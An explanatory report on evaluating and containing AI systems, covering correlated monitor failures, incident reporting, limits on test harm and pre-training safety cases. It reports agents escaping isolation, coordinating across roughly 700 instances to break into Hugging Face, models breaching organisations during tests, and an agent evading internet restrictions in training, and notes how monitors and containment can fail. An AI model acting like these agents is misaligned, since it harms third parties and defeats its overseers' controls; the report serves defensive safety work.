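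Safeguards may also fail together, as backup generators can when they are on the same flooded floor. If three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. But copies of one model may all miss the same 10%. Assessors should measure how often the monitors fail together before multiplying their miss rates. The bands may still help people see which assumption matters most, but a single total would overstate what is known.

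AI evaluators may find the walkdowns at nuclear plants easier to copy than the calculations. Singapore AISI recommends testing a complete AI system, with its tools, filters and memory, under realistic conditions. An inspector who finds that a customer-service agent can issue unlimited refunds can recommend a limit without estimating how often the agent will misbehave.

Incident reporting could work better for AI than for drugs in one respect. A drug regulator's database doesn't show how many people take each drug, but an AI developer has records of how many conversations took place and can calculate the rate of reported incidents per conversation. It can also search those conversations for incidents that nobody reported. The records usually end with the conversation, though. If a user follows an AI system's bad medical advice and falls ill a month later, the user and their doctor may both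 fail to connect the illness with the advice.

Voluntary reports would probably catch strange and sudden failures, such as an agent deleting a company's files, more easily than a small increase in a common harm. Detecting such an increase would require comparing users with similar non-users, as Sentinel does for drugs, and few developers could do this without outside data. Developers may also hesitate to report their own failures, so a regulator would need reports from users and affected companies too.

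### Limits on the harm a test can do

An AI agent can cause real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

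Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Netflix limited the share of users its experiments could affect, took measurements every second and had an automatic stop. These safeguards are worth borrowing, but they need adapting because an AI agent chooses its own actions, whereas a Netflix engineer chooses the fault and how many users it affects. Evaluators therefore have to limit what the agent can reach, and they can't assume that the limits work. They could test them beforehand with harmless attempts to get past them, much as Facebook could have tested its audit tool with commands known to be dangerous. An alarm outside the test environment should also stop every agent if any of them makes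 an unexpected connection.

Isolation makes a test less realistic, but the loss may be smaller than expected. Williams and colleagues had one AI model imitate the responses that a coding agent would get from real software. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions, and at first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original code, past responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Even read-only access needs care, because an agent could leak information through a request that changes nothing.

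These precautions belong in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have usually discussed safety cases for models they are about to release, but in September 2026 OpenAI took up the idea of writing them before training. Starting that early makes sense because safeguards can fail during training. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

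A safety case written before training has to rely on evidence from earlier models and on evidence that the barriers, monitoring and off switch work, because the new model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. A developer that writes and approves its own case also has an incentive to understate the risk, just as a European bank has an incentive to understate its losses when it makes its own projections. Independent reviewers could check the evidence. The developer could test the reviewers by planting flaws in a practice case, such as a monitor that nobody has connected, and measuring what share of them the reviewers find.
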